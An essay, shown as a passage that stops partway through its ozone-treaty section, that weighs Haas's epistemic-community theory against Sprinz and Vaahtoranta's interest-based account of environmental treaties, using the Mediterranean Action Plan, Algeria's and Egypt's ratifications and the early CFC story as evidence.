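# Scientist Networks or State Interests: What Explains Science-Driven Treaties, and What AI Evidence Would Move States

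## The two explanations and what each predicts

Some international treaties grow out of scientific findings. Researchers report that a substance or activity does harm across borders, governments negotiate, and some of them accept limits on their own industries. States have made such treaties on pollution of the Mediterranean Sea, sulphur emissions in Europe and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they have made no comparable treaty on deforestation. Since 2023, governments have also begun to receive organised expert reviews of the risks of artificial intelligence. It is an open question whether this kind of evidence will lead states to an agreement.

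States often take different positions on the same findings. Peter Haas (1992), in his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, notes that there are many examples and cites a study of how American and British regulators assessed the cancer risk of two pesticides, aldrin and dieldrin. If the evidence is the same, something else must explain the difference.

In Haas's explanation, experts who agree on what causes a problem gain the trust of officials and take up posts in ministries, and the governments they advise come to want a treaty. The political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, argue instead that a government asks for strict rules when the problem would hurt its country badly and the remedy is cheap, and resists them when the problem would do little harm and the remedy is expensive.

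### Conventions, protocols and regimes

Many environmental treaties are made in two steps. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) describes a convention as a formal treaty normally open to all or many states. A framework convention sets general objectives, and a later protocol adds specific duties. The guide's example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, followed in 1987 by the Montreal Protocol. States can formally acknowledge a shared concern before they settle who must cut what, so the protocol usually reveals more about the burdens a government is willing to accept.

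Many treaties require ratification, the act by which a state consents to be bound. A state that has only signed such a treaty must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it has no other obligation. The interval between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs.

A state may ratify a treaty and still not do what it promised. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, expect some reluctant states to sign and then comply barely or not at all, because signatories can press other states for resources and influence the next round of talks. An explanation should therefore account for a state's position, meaning what its government demands, accepts or refuses in a negotiation. A list of signatories records these positions imperfectly.

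Treaties are usually part of what scholars of international relations call a regime. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) defines regimes as social institutions made up of the principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that states agree on for one issue area. A regime differs from an international organisation, which is a material entity. Principles contain goals and beliefs about causes. Norms set out general rights and obligations, such as the norm that states should reduce trade barriers conditionally, and are often so general that nobody can say whether a given act breaks them. Rules are concrete, like a target and timetable for tariff cuts in one industry. The distinction between principles and rules bears on the dispute between the two explanations because experts have their most obvious chance to influence principles, which include beliefs about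 causes, while the costs to a national economy come mostly from the rules.

### How experts gain influence

Haas objects that conventional theories of international relations presume that a state's interests, and the best ways of pursuing them, are clear. A government that has never had to think about atmospheric chemistry has no settled interest in it. Two kinds of uncertainty matter most to him: a state's success may depend heavily on what other states choose, and an action may have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Politicians have rules of thumb for some uncertainties, but not for a physical process they do not understand. They need an interpretation of how the process works and what would follow from interfering with it, which raw data will not give them.

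An epistemic community is one possible supplier. Haas defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it, and he adds four features that its members must share. Suppose that several states border a polluted lake. The members of an epistemic community concerned with it would hold

1. common values, which give them a reason to act (the lake ought to support fish and supply drinking water);
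2. common causal beliefs, which link possible policies to outcomes (farm runoff does most of the damage, so treating sewage will not be enough);
3. common standards of validity, by which they decide what counts as evidence (which measurements to trust, and how to settle a disagreement over them);
4. a common policy enterprise, that is, a set of practices directed at the problem out of a conviction that human welfare will benefit (drafting and promoting limits on runoff).

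The members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists. Expertise alone does not qualify a profession either. Economists as a whole share methods and knowledge but not values, though a school within economics, such as the Keynesians, may meet all four conditions. Interest groups do not qualify because their members share aims but not necessarily causal beliefs. Haas proposes distinguishing epistemic communities from interest groups by what they would do if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. He gives the example of whaling politics, in which whale scientists, whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners all took part but only the scientists formed an epistemic community.

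Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's article and reports that researchers rarely identify an epistemic community by the four shared beliefs in his definition. More often they use the term for any group of experts who give policy advice. This weakens much of the apparent support for Haas, since a study showing only that scientists advised a ministry does not test his claim.

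Haas describes a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. It often starts only after a shock, such as a failed policy, a crisis, or expert findings that reach the news and alarm the public. Officials then look for advice, and the experts explain causes and effects and the likely results of different courses of action. Sometimes they tell a government what its interest is, and sometimes they describe the problem in a way that leads ministers to work it out themselves. They also rule out options that, given their understanding of the problem, would not work.

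In the last stage, the experts' influence becomes durable. Officials delegate responsibility to them, and they take positions in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations. The approach they first advised in an emergency becomes the usual way of handling the subject. A government that has adopted their views may then influence others, and an international body where they hold positions can spread those views to several states at once. Haas thinks cooperation can last in this way even after the powerful states that first compelled it can no longer do so.

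Haas reports that the contributors to his special issue drew on two schools of thought about why politicians defer to experts. Organisation theorists presume that officials look for information and defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Students of politics presume that leaders defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. On the second view, experts are close to being instruments, and the theory loses much of what makes it distinctive. Haas tries to accommodate both views. He argues that leaders may be too uncertain to tell which course would serve their political interests, and that experts brought in to give a decision political cover may still steer policy toward goals the leader never had in mind. Both are possible, but the article does not establish that either is usual.

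Haas's account also implies conditions under which experts' influence ends, one of which is the loss of consensus. When experts split into contending factions, he writes, governments have tended to settle the issue on its political merits more than its technical ones. In Dunlop's studies of growth hormones for livestock and of rbST, a biotechnology product that raises milk yields, American and European expert communities read the same evidence differently, and governments used those readings to justify rival policies. Dunlop also discusses work by Youde on South Africa, which describes a "counter-epistemic community" that formed around a different understanding of AIDS and different remedies.

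The other condition is access, because agreed knowledge has little effect until the experts who hold it gain bureaucratic power and use it. Haas expects a group that has established itself to remain until a later crisis casts doubt on its ability to advise. He adds that how far a state's behaviour reflects the experts' preferences "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally." G. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, studied the economists who shaped the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. The negotiation scholar James Sebenius, whose critique Dunlop summarises, suspected that much of the apparent authority of knowledge is really bargaining, in which experts start with a natural coalition of believers and must recruit other parties to make it a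 winning one.

Expert consensus can also work against a treaty. Haas mentions attempts at international commodity agreements, which collapsed after new knowledge convinced the participants that cooperation would bring no joint gains. So his theory predicts that governments will move in whatever direction the experts' causal beliefs point, whether or not those beliefs are true. He says he is concerned with the political influence of the advice, not its correctness.

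### How damage and cost set a position

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta use only two quantities. Ecological vulnerability is the damage a state suffers or expects to suffer from the problem. Abatement cost is what the state must spend to reduce the harmful activity, excluding the cost of the damage. Their 1994 article gives abatement cost as a share of gross domestic or gross national product, so that effort can be compared between small and large economies. Ranking states as high or low on each quantity yields four types.

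| | Low ecological vulnerability | High ecological vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

The four types of state differ in how strict a rule they will ask for. Pushers get the most benefit for their money and ask for the strictest rules. Draggers get the least and are the least enthusiastic. Bystanders and intermediates fall in between. Bystanders could act cheaply but have little ecological reason to, while intermediates have strong ecological reason to act but would find it expensive. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta do not rank these two types against each other.

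"High" and "low" are relative in this scheme. A researcher compares states on one problem and draws the line at the average or some other threshold, so a pusher on one problem may care less, in absolute terms, than a pusher on another. The authors concede that where states differ little, the line becomes arbitrary and the classification less robust. The scheme can be used to predict which states will be stricter than others, but it is much less informative about whether any will be strict enough for a treaty.

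Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer technology as the main reason a state's position can change. When a new process or substitute lowers abatement costs, draggers and intermediates should accept stricter rules. DuPont's work on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, is an example. A state whose firms expect to sell the cleaner technology also has an economic motive for strict rules. Side payments also work by changing a state's incentives. A richer state can give a poorer one money or some other benefit in return for its support. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta think this is most effective when the sum is small relative to the donor's wealth and large relative to the recipient's.

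Some critics wanted a simpler theory, with abatement cost as the only variable. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta replied that such a theory could not explain why a state would ever accept a costly remedy. Other critics wanted more variables, including public pressure, scientific understanding and the influence of international institutions, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta partly agreed. They wrote in 2002 that vulnerability may not produce a response by itself, but that "the scientifically informed perception of an ecological risk" can make decision makers act. A state's position may therefore change even if its environment does not. In their example, China should favour cuts in greenhouse gases if it came to judge its low-lying coast more exposed to rising seas. They say the same applies to abatement costs, which governments also have to perceive.

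That is a larger concession than it may seem, because the causes in the original scheme are environmental and economic, and a researcher can measure them from outside. Once perception also counts as a cause, someone has to shape it, and Haas's theory is about who does.

### The two accounts in one inequality

A simple notation helps to show where the accounts agree. It belongs to neither Haas nor Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, and serves here only for comparison. Let q be the probability that a government gives to the harm, D the damage that a strict rule would spare its country if the harm is real, and C the country's abatement cost, with D and C both as shares of national income. The government backs the rule when

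q × D > C.

Suppose D is 3% of a state's national income and C is 1%. If the government puts the probability of harm, q, at 0.2, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 3% = 0.6%, which is less than the cost, so it refuses the rule. If new evidence raises q to 0.5, the expected benefit rises to 1.5% and the government supports the rule. With q still at 0.2, it would also support the rule if a cheaper technology cut C to 0.5%, or if it received a side payment worth more than 0.4% of national income. An observer who saw only the change of position could not tell which of these had happened.

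Dividing both sides by D shows that the government will act only if the probability exceeds C/D, which is one third in the example. The four types differ in how much persuading they need, as a set of invented figures illustrates.

| Type | D | C | Government supports the rule if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 4% | 0.5% | above 0.125 |
| Intermediate | 4% | 2% | above 0.5 |
| Bystander | 1% | 0.5% | above 0.5 |
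| Dragger | 1% | 2% | never high enough |

The tie in the middle is a coincidence of the figures used, and the last row matters more. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the remedy costs more than the total damage it would avoid, even certainty about the harm will not persuade the government to act. Evidence could still move such a state by showing that the damage would be larger than it had thought or that the remedy would cost less.

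The inequality leaves out a lot. It treats a government as a single decision-maker with no special fear of catastrophe and no preference for the present over the future. D counts only the damage the rule would prevent, which shrinks if other large polluters stay outside the treaty.

Within these limits the accounts are compatible. Experts may set q, and they may also revise D and C, since governments get their estimates of damage and technical cost from specialists. Dunlop says that Haas's framework was meant to complement theories based on interests and cost-benefit calculation. On this reading, Haas explains how a government arrives at its estimates, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta explain how it acts on them. A state that changes its position at moderate cost soon after an alarming report fits both accounts equally well, so its case doesn't help us choose between them.

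The two explanations disagree about what a state does once the figures are settled. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect the figures to determine its position, whoever runs the ministry. Haas holds that a state may respond to new knowledge by electing "to pursue entirely new objectives". He also expects the shared beliefs of an epistemic community to outweigh the pressure on its members to tell their superiors what suits them. Once in office, such experts could lead a government to back a rule even where q × D is less than C, because the government has come to value protecting the sea or the atmosphere for its own sake. Algeria's change of position on Mediterranean pollution may be an example. Under the interest-based explanation, a state has no reason to back such a rule.

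Defenders of either theory can easily explain away a case that doesn't fit. If a government accepts a rule that seems to cost more than it is worth, a defender of the interest-based explanation can say that its q must have been higher than anyone supposed. If experts hold every relevant post and the government still refuses, a defender of Haas can appeal to his proviso about power. Both replies are legitimate, but a theory that is always defended this way predicts nothing. The remedy is to use estimates of q, D and C, and records of who held which post, that date from before the government's position changed. Haas's advice on method partly meets this need. He asks researchers to identify a community's members and beliefs, trace what they did, compare countries where they were active with countries where they were not, and look at policy before and after their arrival.

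### Four rival predictions

The two explanations predict different first movers. Haas would expect them to be states where members of the epistemic community already hold office, even if those states are not especially exposed to the problem. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would expect them to be "pushers", states that are exposed and have cheap remedies. The two groups may overlap, because a country that suffers badly from a problem has reason to employ people who study it. When they do overlap, the order in which states act is weak evidence for one explanation over the other. More useful evidence comes from states that belong to only one group, such as an exposed state with cheap remedies and no established experts, or a state with well-placed experts and little exposure.

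The two explanations also differ about what happens just before a state changes its position. Haas's account predicts a shock or a new finding, then a turn to the experts, then appointments or delegated authority, and finally the change of position. The interest-based explanation predicts that the change will follow a fall in abatement cost, an offer of a side payment or a higher estimate of the damage to that particular country. A new scientific assessment by itself is ambiguous, for the reason already given. If a state changes its position after a cheap substitute appears, in a year with no new science, that supports Sprinz and Vaahtoranta. Haas's account gains support when the change follows the experts' arrival in a ministry while costs and damage estimates stay the same.

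Haas would attribute lasting differences between states to experts' unequal access to their governments. If the same expert community has similar access in two countries, their positions should converge, even if one country faces much higher costs. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect the difference to persist as long as the countries' vulnerability and costs differ, however well both governments understand the science. This is probably the hardest of the four tests for Haas, who admits that earlier studies of consensual knowledge had not explained how experts persuade a resistant state to accept a policy it sees as against its interests.

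The last prediction is about when states reverse their positions. The state with D at 3% and q at 0.5 expects a benefit of 1.5% of national income and supports a rule that costs 1%. If the cost rises to 2% and the expected benefit stays the same, the interest-based explanation predicts that the government will withdraw its support or press for a weaker rule. Haas would expect the support to hold as long as the experts keep both their consensus and their posts, because the ministry has by then built its routines around their view of the problem. If the cost instead stays at 1% and a new government dismisses the experts, his account suggests that the support would weaken. The interest-based explanation predicts no change in that case unless the government's estimates of the harm or the cost also change.

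## The Mediterranean Action Plan

Haas first developed his account of experts in *Do regimes matter?* (1989), a study of Mediterranean pollution control published three years before his general theory. The Mediterranean is nearly closed, and *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Frantzi, 2007) cites estimates that its water takes between 80 and 200 years to renew itself, so pollution from the coastal states tends to stay for a long time. Three of those states, in the north-west, are highly industrialised, while several on the southern and eastern shores are developing countries. In the early 1970s the most noticeable pollution was oil, which washed up on the beaches as tar.

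### What the treaties required

Mediterranean governments adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which was then three years old. The plan included a research programme, MED POL, to find out how polluted the sea was. States signed the legal part of the plan, the Barcelona Convention, in February 1976, and it entered into force two years later, according to UNEP. Two protocols came with the convention, one on dumping from ships and aircraft and the other on cooperation after oil spills. The parties later added protocols on pollution from land (1980), protected areas (1982), offshore drilling (1994), hazardous waste (1996) and coastal planning (2008).

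The 1980 protocol matters most for the dispute between the two explanations because it concerns each state's own factories, farms and sewers. One scientific assessment did much to shift attention from oil to pollution from land. In 1978 a group of UN agencies reported that up to 80% of the sea's pollution came from activities on land. Frantzi notes that the agencies used a rapid estimation method, without real measurements, and later withdrew the report because of errors. Its main conclusion nevertheless alarmed UNEP and the Mediterranean governments. This is compatible with Haas's theory, which concerns the influence of expert advice and doesn't claim that the advice is sound. However, the episode is poor evidence that governments respond to good data.

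Acting on the finding would be expensive because governments would have to deal with the waste of whole cities and industries, but the protocol did not oblige them to. Kütting (2000), in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, points out that the protocol lists substances to control but sets no emission limits, and calls only for the parties to adopt guidelines on limits gradually. Frantzi adds that the text has no targets or deadlines. The drafters took their list of substances from European Community law and from rules for the north-east Atlantic, so the protocol probably added little to what France and Italy, as Community members, already had to do.

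### How ecologists gained power

Eighteen countries took part in the plan. Drawing partly on interviews, Haas compared countries to see whether those where experts had gained influence did more about pollution. He also followed countries over time to see whether their policies changed after the experts arrived.

The epistemic community in this case consisted of ecologists. Haas says they shared specific causal beliefs as well as a faith in the scientific method, which alone would not have made them an epistemic community. He contrasts the Convention's definition of pollution with narrower definitions from other disciplines.

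This community was small and badly equipped when the plan began. According to Kütting, the region had almost no base in marine science, its laboratories measured pollution in different ways, and scientists had not agreed on where the pollution came from or what to do about it. Building that agreement was one of the plan's first tasks, and UNEP and other UN agencies paid for the work. Governments nominated national research centres to take part in seven pilot projects, which UNEP approved in 1975. UNEP directed its resources to the countries that needed them most.

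In Haas's account, this money and equipment had political as well as scientific effects. Ecologists who had previously had very little standing at home became the obvious advisers on a subject that ministers did not understand, and in several countries they captured the environment ministry. From there they pressed their governments to comply with the plan and, working with their counterparts abroad, to accept stronger and broader rules. Haas borrows from organisation theory a distinction between learning a better way to reach an existing goal and learning to want a new one, and he argues that the ecologists led their governments to adopt new goals.

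Most governments signed the Convention in 1976, before UNEP's equipment could have done much for anyone's career. The experts who gained ministries through the plan can therefore explain why support for it later spread and deepened, but not why it was created. To explain its founding, Haas has to rely on the scientists who raised the alarm and got the negotiations started.

### Algeria from 1976 to 1983

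Algeria, as mentioned earlier, may be an example of a state that came to back a rule because experts had changed what it wanted. As early as 1972, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization sent the authorities an adviser on marine pollution, and a UN consultant described the harbours as "evil smelling places", some with oil and gas bubbling to the surface. Algeria nevertheless stayed away from the Barcelona conference four years later. Haas recalls that officials from many developing countries then strongly objected to negotiating with industrial countries they regarded as exploiters.

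Meanwhile the damage was becoming hard to ignore. Zinc killed shellfish at Ghazaouet in 1975, and waste from pulp and paper production killed fish at Mostaganem in 1976. Fish also died at Annaba, where the pollutants came from phosphate fertiliser, and at Arzew and Skikda, where they came from petrochemicals. Discoloured water and tar on the beaches alarmed people on the coast.

Scientists studied this pollution, partly through the network that UNEP was building. For example, Ali Bakalem published a preliminary study of industrial pollution on Algeria's western coast in the proceedings of a 1980 workshop that UNEP helped organise. In Haas's account, ecologists supported by UNEP gained influence inside the Algerian government and reversed its position.

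The treaty record broadly matches that account. Algeria did not sign the land-based sources protocol when other states did in May 1980. UNEP records that it joined the Convention in February 1981 and the protocols on dumping and emergencies a month later. It joined the land-based sources protocol on 2 May 1983. A state that has not signed a treaty joins by accession, which binds it just as ratification does. Algeria was the fifth state to join that protocol and Egypt became the sixth on 18 May. The protocol entered into force the following month.

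A shock came first, then expert advice, then influence for the experts and finally a new position, roughly as Haas's theory predicts. But the interest-based explanation fits about as well. The dead fish were damage to Algeria, much of it from industry on its own coast, and they gave the government reason to raise its estimate of the country's ecological vulnerability before its position changed. Ecologists had to connect the fish with the paper mill, but an interest-based explanation that allows for perception, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's later version does, can account for their role. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require Algerian estimates from before 1981 of what controls would cost and what they would save.

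### The comparison between countries

Ratification dates give a rough check on Haas's other comparisons. The dates below come from UNEP and, for the Convention, from RAC/SPA's *Signatures and Ratifications of the Barcelona Convention and the SPA/BD protocol* (2010), a list from the plan's centre for protected areas.

| State | Joined the Convention | Joined the land-based sources protocol | Accepted its 1996 amendments |
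|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | July 1977 | October 1981 | June 1998 |
| France | March 1978 | July 1982 | March 2001 |
| Israel | March 1978 | February 1991 | June 2009 |
| Egypt | August 1978 | May 1983 | No |
| Syria | December 1978 | December 1993 | April 2008 |
| Libya | January 1979 | June 1989 | No |
| Italy | February 1979 | July 1985 | September 1999 |
| Algeria | February 1981 | May 1983 | No |

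Egypt resembles Algeria in Haas's account, but its rapid industrial growth makes it, in one respect, stronger evidence for his argument. Between 1973 and 1984 its industry grew by 10.3% a year, the fastest rate in the region, compared with 1.4% in France. A poor country industrialising that fast should be a dragger, or an intermediate if pollution hurts it badly, and neither type should be among the first to accept limits on industrial discharges. Yet Egypt was among the first six. Foreign aid complicates this evidence. Haas got some of his Egyptian data from officials of the American aid agency USAID in Alexandria, and when such an agency pays for part of the abatement, the country's own cost falls.

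Italy was slower, signing the protocol in 1980 but taking five years to ratify it. It had no full environment ministry until 1986. The delay partly fits the argument, since Italian ecologists had no such ministry to take over during those years. But Italy ratified before the ministry existed, so expert control of an environment ministry cannot be necessary for ratification.

In France, the foreign ministry kept control of policy on the plan, and ecologists did not redirect the government as Haas says they did elsewhere. His 1990 book, *Saving the Mediterranean*, describes how France blocked research, in a passage that Kütting quotes. Scientists completed only two of the thirteen research projects agreed by 1976. Studies of how pollutants travel through the air, settle as sediment and behave in the open sea remained unfinished because France, a major funder, blocked their funding. The results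 might have undercut its position on which pollutants and pathways the land-based sources protocol should cover.

France, which had a clear interest in the outcome, was therefore deciding what the experts could find out. This is a problem for any account in which evidence comes first and states then adjust their interests to it. It is less of a problem for Haas, who would expect a state to treat science as a bargaining tool where ecologists lack power. Yet France was also the second state to join the protocol, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early support shows expert influence. France had helped to shape the text and already had similar obligations in Europe, which seems enough to explain why it joined early.

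Libya and Syria had no scientific establishment for UNEP to strengthen, so on Haas's account they should have joined late. Both joined the Convention more than two years before Algeria, but Libya joined the land-based sources protocol six years after Algeria, and Syria ten years after. This difference probably supports Haas's account. The Convention required almost nothing of states, and they joined it with or without scientists, whereas the protocol affected domestic industry, and only there did Libya and Syria fall behind.

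Israel does not fit the pattern, because it had marine scientists and still waited until 1991. The research centre in Haifa supplied the longest run of mercury measurements in MED POL's early database.

### Pressure, opinion and expected benefits

Haas uses trade figures to argue against the explanation that France, rather than ecologists, moved Algeria toward the treaty. One school of international relations holds that cooperation needs a dominant state to compel or pay others to take part, and France was the obvious candidate in the western Mediterranean. But over the period Haas examined, France's economic influence over Algeria weakened as Algeria moved toward the treaty. France's share of Algerian imports fell from 32% to 23%, and its share of Algerian exports from 22% to 13.4%.

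Trade is only one channel of influence, and France had another in its control over research money. But French power over the result seems to have been limited, because the protocol as adopted covers pollution carried through the air as well as by rivers, and France had not wanted airborne pollution studied.

Haas also considers whether governments were responding to public opinion, and finds too little organised concern to explain what they did. Israel, for instance, had only four small environmental groups. The alarm on the Algerian coast shows that people can object to pollution without belonging to a movement, though it is hard to say how much their objections influenced a one-party government.

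Haas argues against the explanation that governments simply foresaw that they would all gain from a cleaner sea, because many developing countries' hostility to negotiating with the North was far stronger than any shared dislike of pollution. His argument is persuasive for 1976, since Algeria, given the state of its harbours, would have had good reason to go to Barcelona if the benefits had been obvious. It is less persuasive for 1983, because by then Algeria had lost fish at several ports and UNEP had been handing out equipment for eight years.

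Haas concludes that agreement among the ecologists mainly gave them bureaucratic power, which is a narrower claim than his theory is often taken to make. Because they agreed, they could offer a government a single programme and the people to run it. Once they held the relevant posts, their programme became the government's position, and they did not need to convince the whole cabinet that the sea was in danger. This implies that if the ecologists lost those posts, support for the plan should weaken even if the science stayed the same.

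### How much the case proves

The Mediterranean is an easy test of Haas's argument because the subject was technical, governments knew little about it, and a UN agency was ready to pay for scientists. Failure under those conditions would have counted strongly against the argument. The case shows that experts can gain power in this way, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the stakes are higher or governments already have firm views.

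Experts' strength is also hard to measure. If a researcher calls experts strong in a country because they run its environment ministry, and then counts the ministry's rules and its support for the plan as results of that strength, the cause and the effect are almost the same. Setting up and staffing an environment ministry is already a large part of having an environmental policy. A measure taken before any country changed its position would be safer. In 1977 UNEP published a directory of the region's research centres, which Haas cites. A count of each country's centres and scientists at that date would come closer to what is needed to test the theory.

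Haas notes that UNEP combined its water quality figures by region to avoid embarrassing individual states, so no one can use them to check whether countries with powerful ecologists had cleaner coasts than the rest.

An interest-based reading is easy to construct. Frantzi puts tourism's share of national product at 29% and 35% in some Mediterranean countries, and tourist receipts in the region rose every year from 1973 to 1984. Fisheries suffered directly, as the Algerian incidents show. UNEP's equipment and training were the kind of side payment that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect to be most effective, modest for the donor and valuable to the recipient. A protocol with no limits or deadlines imposed very little abatement cost on the states that joined, so C in the earlier notation was close to zero, and even a small and doubtful benefit would have been enough for a state to join.

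Haas replies that self-interested states would have been free riders. A state that wanted only a cleaner sea could have left the cleanup to its neighbours, and one that wanted only instruments could have accepted them and done nothing more. Such self-interest should have produced a treaty that every state signed and none carried out, but Haas found that governments adopted their own controls.

Frantzi reports that scientists consider pollution from land to be concentrated near the coast. This weakens the reply, which would be strong if pollution spread evenly through the sea. A city that treats its sewage gets cleaner beaches whatever its neighbours do, and Algeria could not have protected its fish at Mostaganem by waiting for Italy to act. When most of the benefit stays at home, a government has a selfish reason to clean up and little to gain from free-riding.

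State interests are a weaker explanation of when each state joined. UNEP offered help to developing countries from 1975, and the protocol was as cheap for Syria as for Egypt, yet Egypt joined ten years earlier. A state without marine scientists had little use for the instruments and no one to tell it about the damage to its own coast. Differences in expertise may therefore explain some of the timing, even if costs and damage explain the eventual decision to join. Lebanon was the last original signatory to ratify, but it spent most of those years in civil war, so its delay supports neither explanation.

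### Whether science still drives the plan

Haas expects experts to keep shaping policy once they have established themselves. Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, tested whether this had happened, using MED POL's data, the plan's documents and interviews. They concluded that Haas's theory explains how the plan came about but not how it now works. Their evidence mostly concerns how it now works. For the plan's origins they relied on Haas's history, so their agreement with him does not independently confirm his theory.

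They first looked for a trend in pollution between 1975 and 1993 but could not find one because the measurements were too scattered. According to Frantzi's thesis, which contains the article, sixteen countries had submitted about 10,000 samples of marine life from 812 monitoring stations, tested for metals and other trace elements. At 727 of the stations, there were fewer than 25 observations over the whole period across all substances and species. The best record of mercury, from Haifa, had 98 observations of one fish species in six separate years and showed fairly stable levels.

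Later monitoring had similar gaps. Only eleven countries signed monitoring agreements with MED POL between 1999 and 2004. Most of the others ran their own programmes but did not report the findings to MED POL. One interviewee said that reporting depended less on a country's capacity than on its willingness. Another said that "the gap between scientifically correct and politically acceptable is huge". The plan had no permanent scientific advisory board, unlike the conventions for the Baltic and the north-east Atlantic. All 25 interviews were with people in Athens, many of them on the plan's staff or at a Greek research centre, so they provide little evidence of what ministries in Algiers or Cairo did with the data.

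Even so, the plan continued to produce policy. In 1997 the parties adopted a programme that finally set targets and dates for the protocol on land-based sources, with 2025 as the main deadline. By 2005 every country had drawn up an inventory of its pollution sources and a national action plan. Countries usually lacked measurements, so they calculated discharges from standard emission factors. Frantzi infers that institutions now drive the plan more than science does. This counts against the view that governments keep learning from new evidence. It fits better with Haas's point about bureaucratic power, since officials already in post can keep a programme going without new findings.

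The later record of Algeria and Egypt, Haas's two best cases, is harder for him to explain. States amended the land-based sources protocol in 1996, and IW:LEARN's *Barcelona Convention for the Protection of the Mediterranean Sea Against Pollution* lists both countries among the five parties that have not accepted the changes. Syria, which had no scientific establishment in Haas's day, accepted them in 2008. Algeria has stayed involved in the plan, ratifying the new protocols on biodiversity in 2007 and on pollution from ships in 2016. But if ecologists had permanently changed what the two governments wanted, one would expect both to have accepted the revised rules on land-based pollution, where they had once acted early. The dates alone do not show why they didn't. The ecologists may have lost their posts, which would fit Haas's theory, or the revised protocol may have required more than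 the governments thought it was worth, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would suppose.

Kütting's more basic complaint is that scholars have praised the plan for the wrong thing. She distinguishes institutional effectiveness, meaning how well the organisation works and whether it changes its members' behaviour, from environmental effectiveness, meaning whether it prevents or reverses the damage. A protocol that brings hostile states together for regular reviews is an institutional success, but she finds hardly any environmental benefit, because the protocols set no firm limits and policymakers did not act on MED POL's results. She cites Boxer, who attributes the shortage of research money to governments not wanting data that they would have to act on at great expense, which is close to an interest-based explanation.

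Her argument does not refute Haas, who set out to explain why states supported the plan, but it makes that support less significant. A government's support is strong evidence of expert influence only if it commits the government to something burdensome, and for the first two decades the land-based sources protocol contained few definite requirements.

Evidence on the condition of the sea has been discouraging but incomplete. Press reports in 1986 described the Mediterranean as becoming cleaner. In *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean*, written in the early 2010s, Costa describes the regime as fairly successful until about 1990, after which it lost momentum, and says that official assessments had consistently found no general improvement. Of roughly 600 coastal cities with more than 10,000 people, 69% had a sewage treatment plant, often in poor condition. The European Union had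 set aside only €33 million over four years for a campaign to clean up the sea by 2020, or 9% of its regional funds for the Mediterranean. The population around the sea had grown enormously, and no one can say how much worse the water would have become without the plan.

When the campaign ended, the European Environment Agency's *Towards a cleaner Mediterranean* (2020) reported achievements along with gaps that were undermining progress. That year, TRT World's *The Mediterranean is under stress, needs urgent action, says a UN report* quoted the head of the Barcelona Convention's secretariat on environmental degradation that the region had still not halted. Monitoring has improved since Frantzi and Lovett's study. UNEP says that its 2023 report on the quality of the sea relied heavily on data from the countries themselves. In 2021 and 2023, the parties also adopted six new or updated regional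 plans under the amended protocol that Algeria and Egypt have not accepted. The plans contain binding measures and targets, and one covers urban wastewater.

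## The ozone treaty explained by scientists' influence

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required far more of governments than the Mediterranean protocol on pollution from land. Its parties agreed to halve their use of CFCs, a profitable group of industrial chemicals, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone over the countries where most people live. If experts persuaded governments to do that, Haas's theory holds even for costly treaties.

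### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. It makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. CFCs date from the 1930s. They were cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, plastic foam and electronics.

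The stability that made CFCs useful also makes them harmful. Most other gases break down or wash out in rain, but CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and can stay there for decades. Then

1. ultraviolet radiation splits a CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom (Cl);
2. the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂);
3. the chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

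A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. In the extreme cold over Antarctica, reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles speed up the damage.

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying rocket emissions, proposed that chlorine could set off such a chain reaction, but they thought the stratosphere held very little free chlorine. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a large source of it. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), in which Haas applies his theory to the ozone treaty, notes that James Lovelock had already detected CFCs in the air but assumed they were harmless. Lovelock's case illustrates Haas's general point that measurements mean little until someone interprets them.

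### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Besides publishing their research, Molina and Rowland held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and called for cosmetic sprays containing CFCs to be boycotted and banned. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a fierce response from industry, including full-page advertisements that questioned the science. But several American firms switched to other propellants, which were cheaper, and advertised the change. In 1978 American regulators banned non-essential CFC sprays. Canada and Sweden also introduced bans, but most of Europe did not.

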